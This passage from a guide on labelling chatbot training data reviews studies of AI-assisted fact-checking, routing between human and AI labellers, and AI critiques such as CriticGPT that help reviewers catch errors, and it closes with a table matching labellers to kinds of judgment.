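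Jain and colleagues then gave workers different kinds of AI help with the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised a single worker's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but misled workers when it was wrong, so it brought no clear overall gain.

When several workers who saw the quotations voted on each sentence, routing reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since these workers came from a pool that had already done similar tasks. In a later round, unaided workers were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate.

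*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another approach, a router by Miranda and colleagues that chooses a mix of human and AI labels by predicting how well a reward model would perform after training on various mixes. The experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but did not show whether the benefit carries over to full RLHF. If the router's test labels favour fluent false answers, it will also send items to labellers with the same preference.

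Human labels can also serve as examples for AI judges. Liu and colleagues' prompts for the judges included similar comparisons that people had already labelled.

### AI critiques that help people find errors

An AI model can point out possible flaws for a person to judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to list the flaws in summaries. Labellers who also saw up to eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

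To check whether these flaws were real, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without. The share of their complaints that were valid was similar, at 71% with critiques and 73% without. But labellers made more complaints with critiques, so false alarms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

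McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques. Their human reviewers were experienced contractors who took about 50 minutes per critique. On naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's code, judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the contractors did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

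McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a wrong critique can still persuade a reviewer.

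More recent translation studies also found savings. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people who started from AI-marked errors marked 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5, while the budget fell by 24%. The extra marks weren't necessarily real errors, however. In another study, correcting AI annotations cut working time by up to 12%.

None of these studies compared a chatbot trained on labels made with critiques to one trained on labels made without them. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. A developer can check for this by having some people label without AI help and comparing their accuracy with that of assisted labellers on the reference sample.

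### Matching labellers to judgments

The table suggests where to start, but results on the reference sample should take priority.

| Judgment | Labeller to try first | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A clear property of a short text | AI judge or crowd majority | Expert labels on contested topics |
| What users like or find offensive | People who represent those users | Repeated items |
| Facts in a fluent answer | AI judge with search, and people with sources for uncertain items | A random sample of confident verdicts |
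| Errors in code | Programmers with tests and AI critiques | Planted bugs and false alarms |
| Quality of specialist advice or research | Experts in that exact subject | Agreement between experts |
| Sycophancy or deception | Trained labellers with written criteria | Planted cases and harmless lookalikes |
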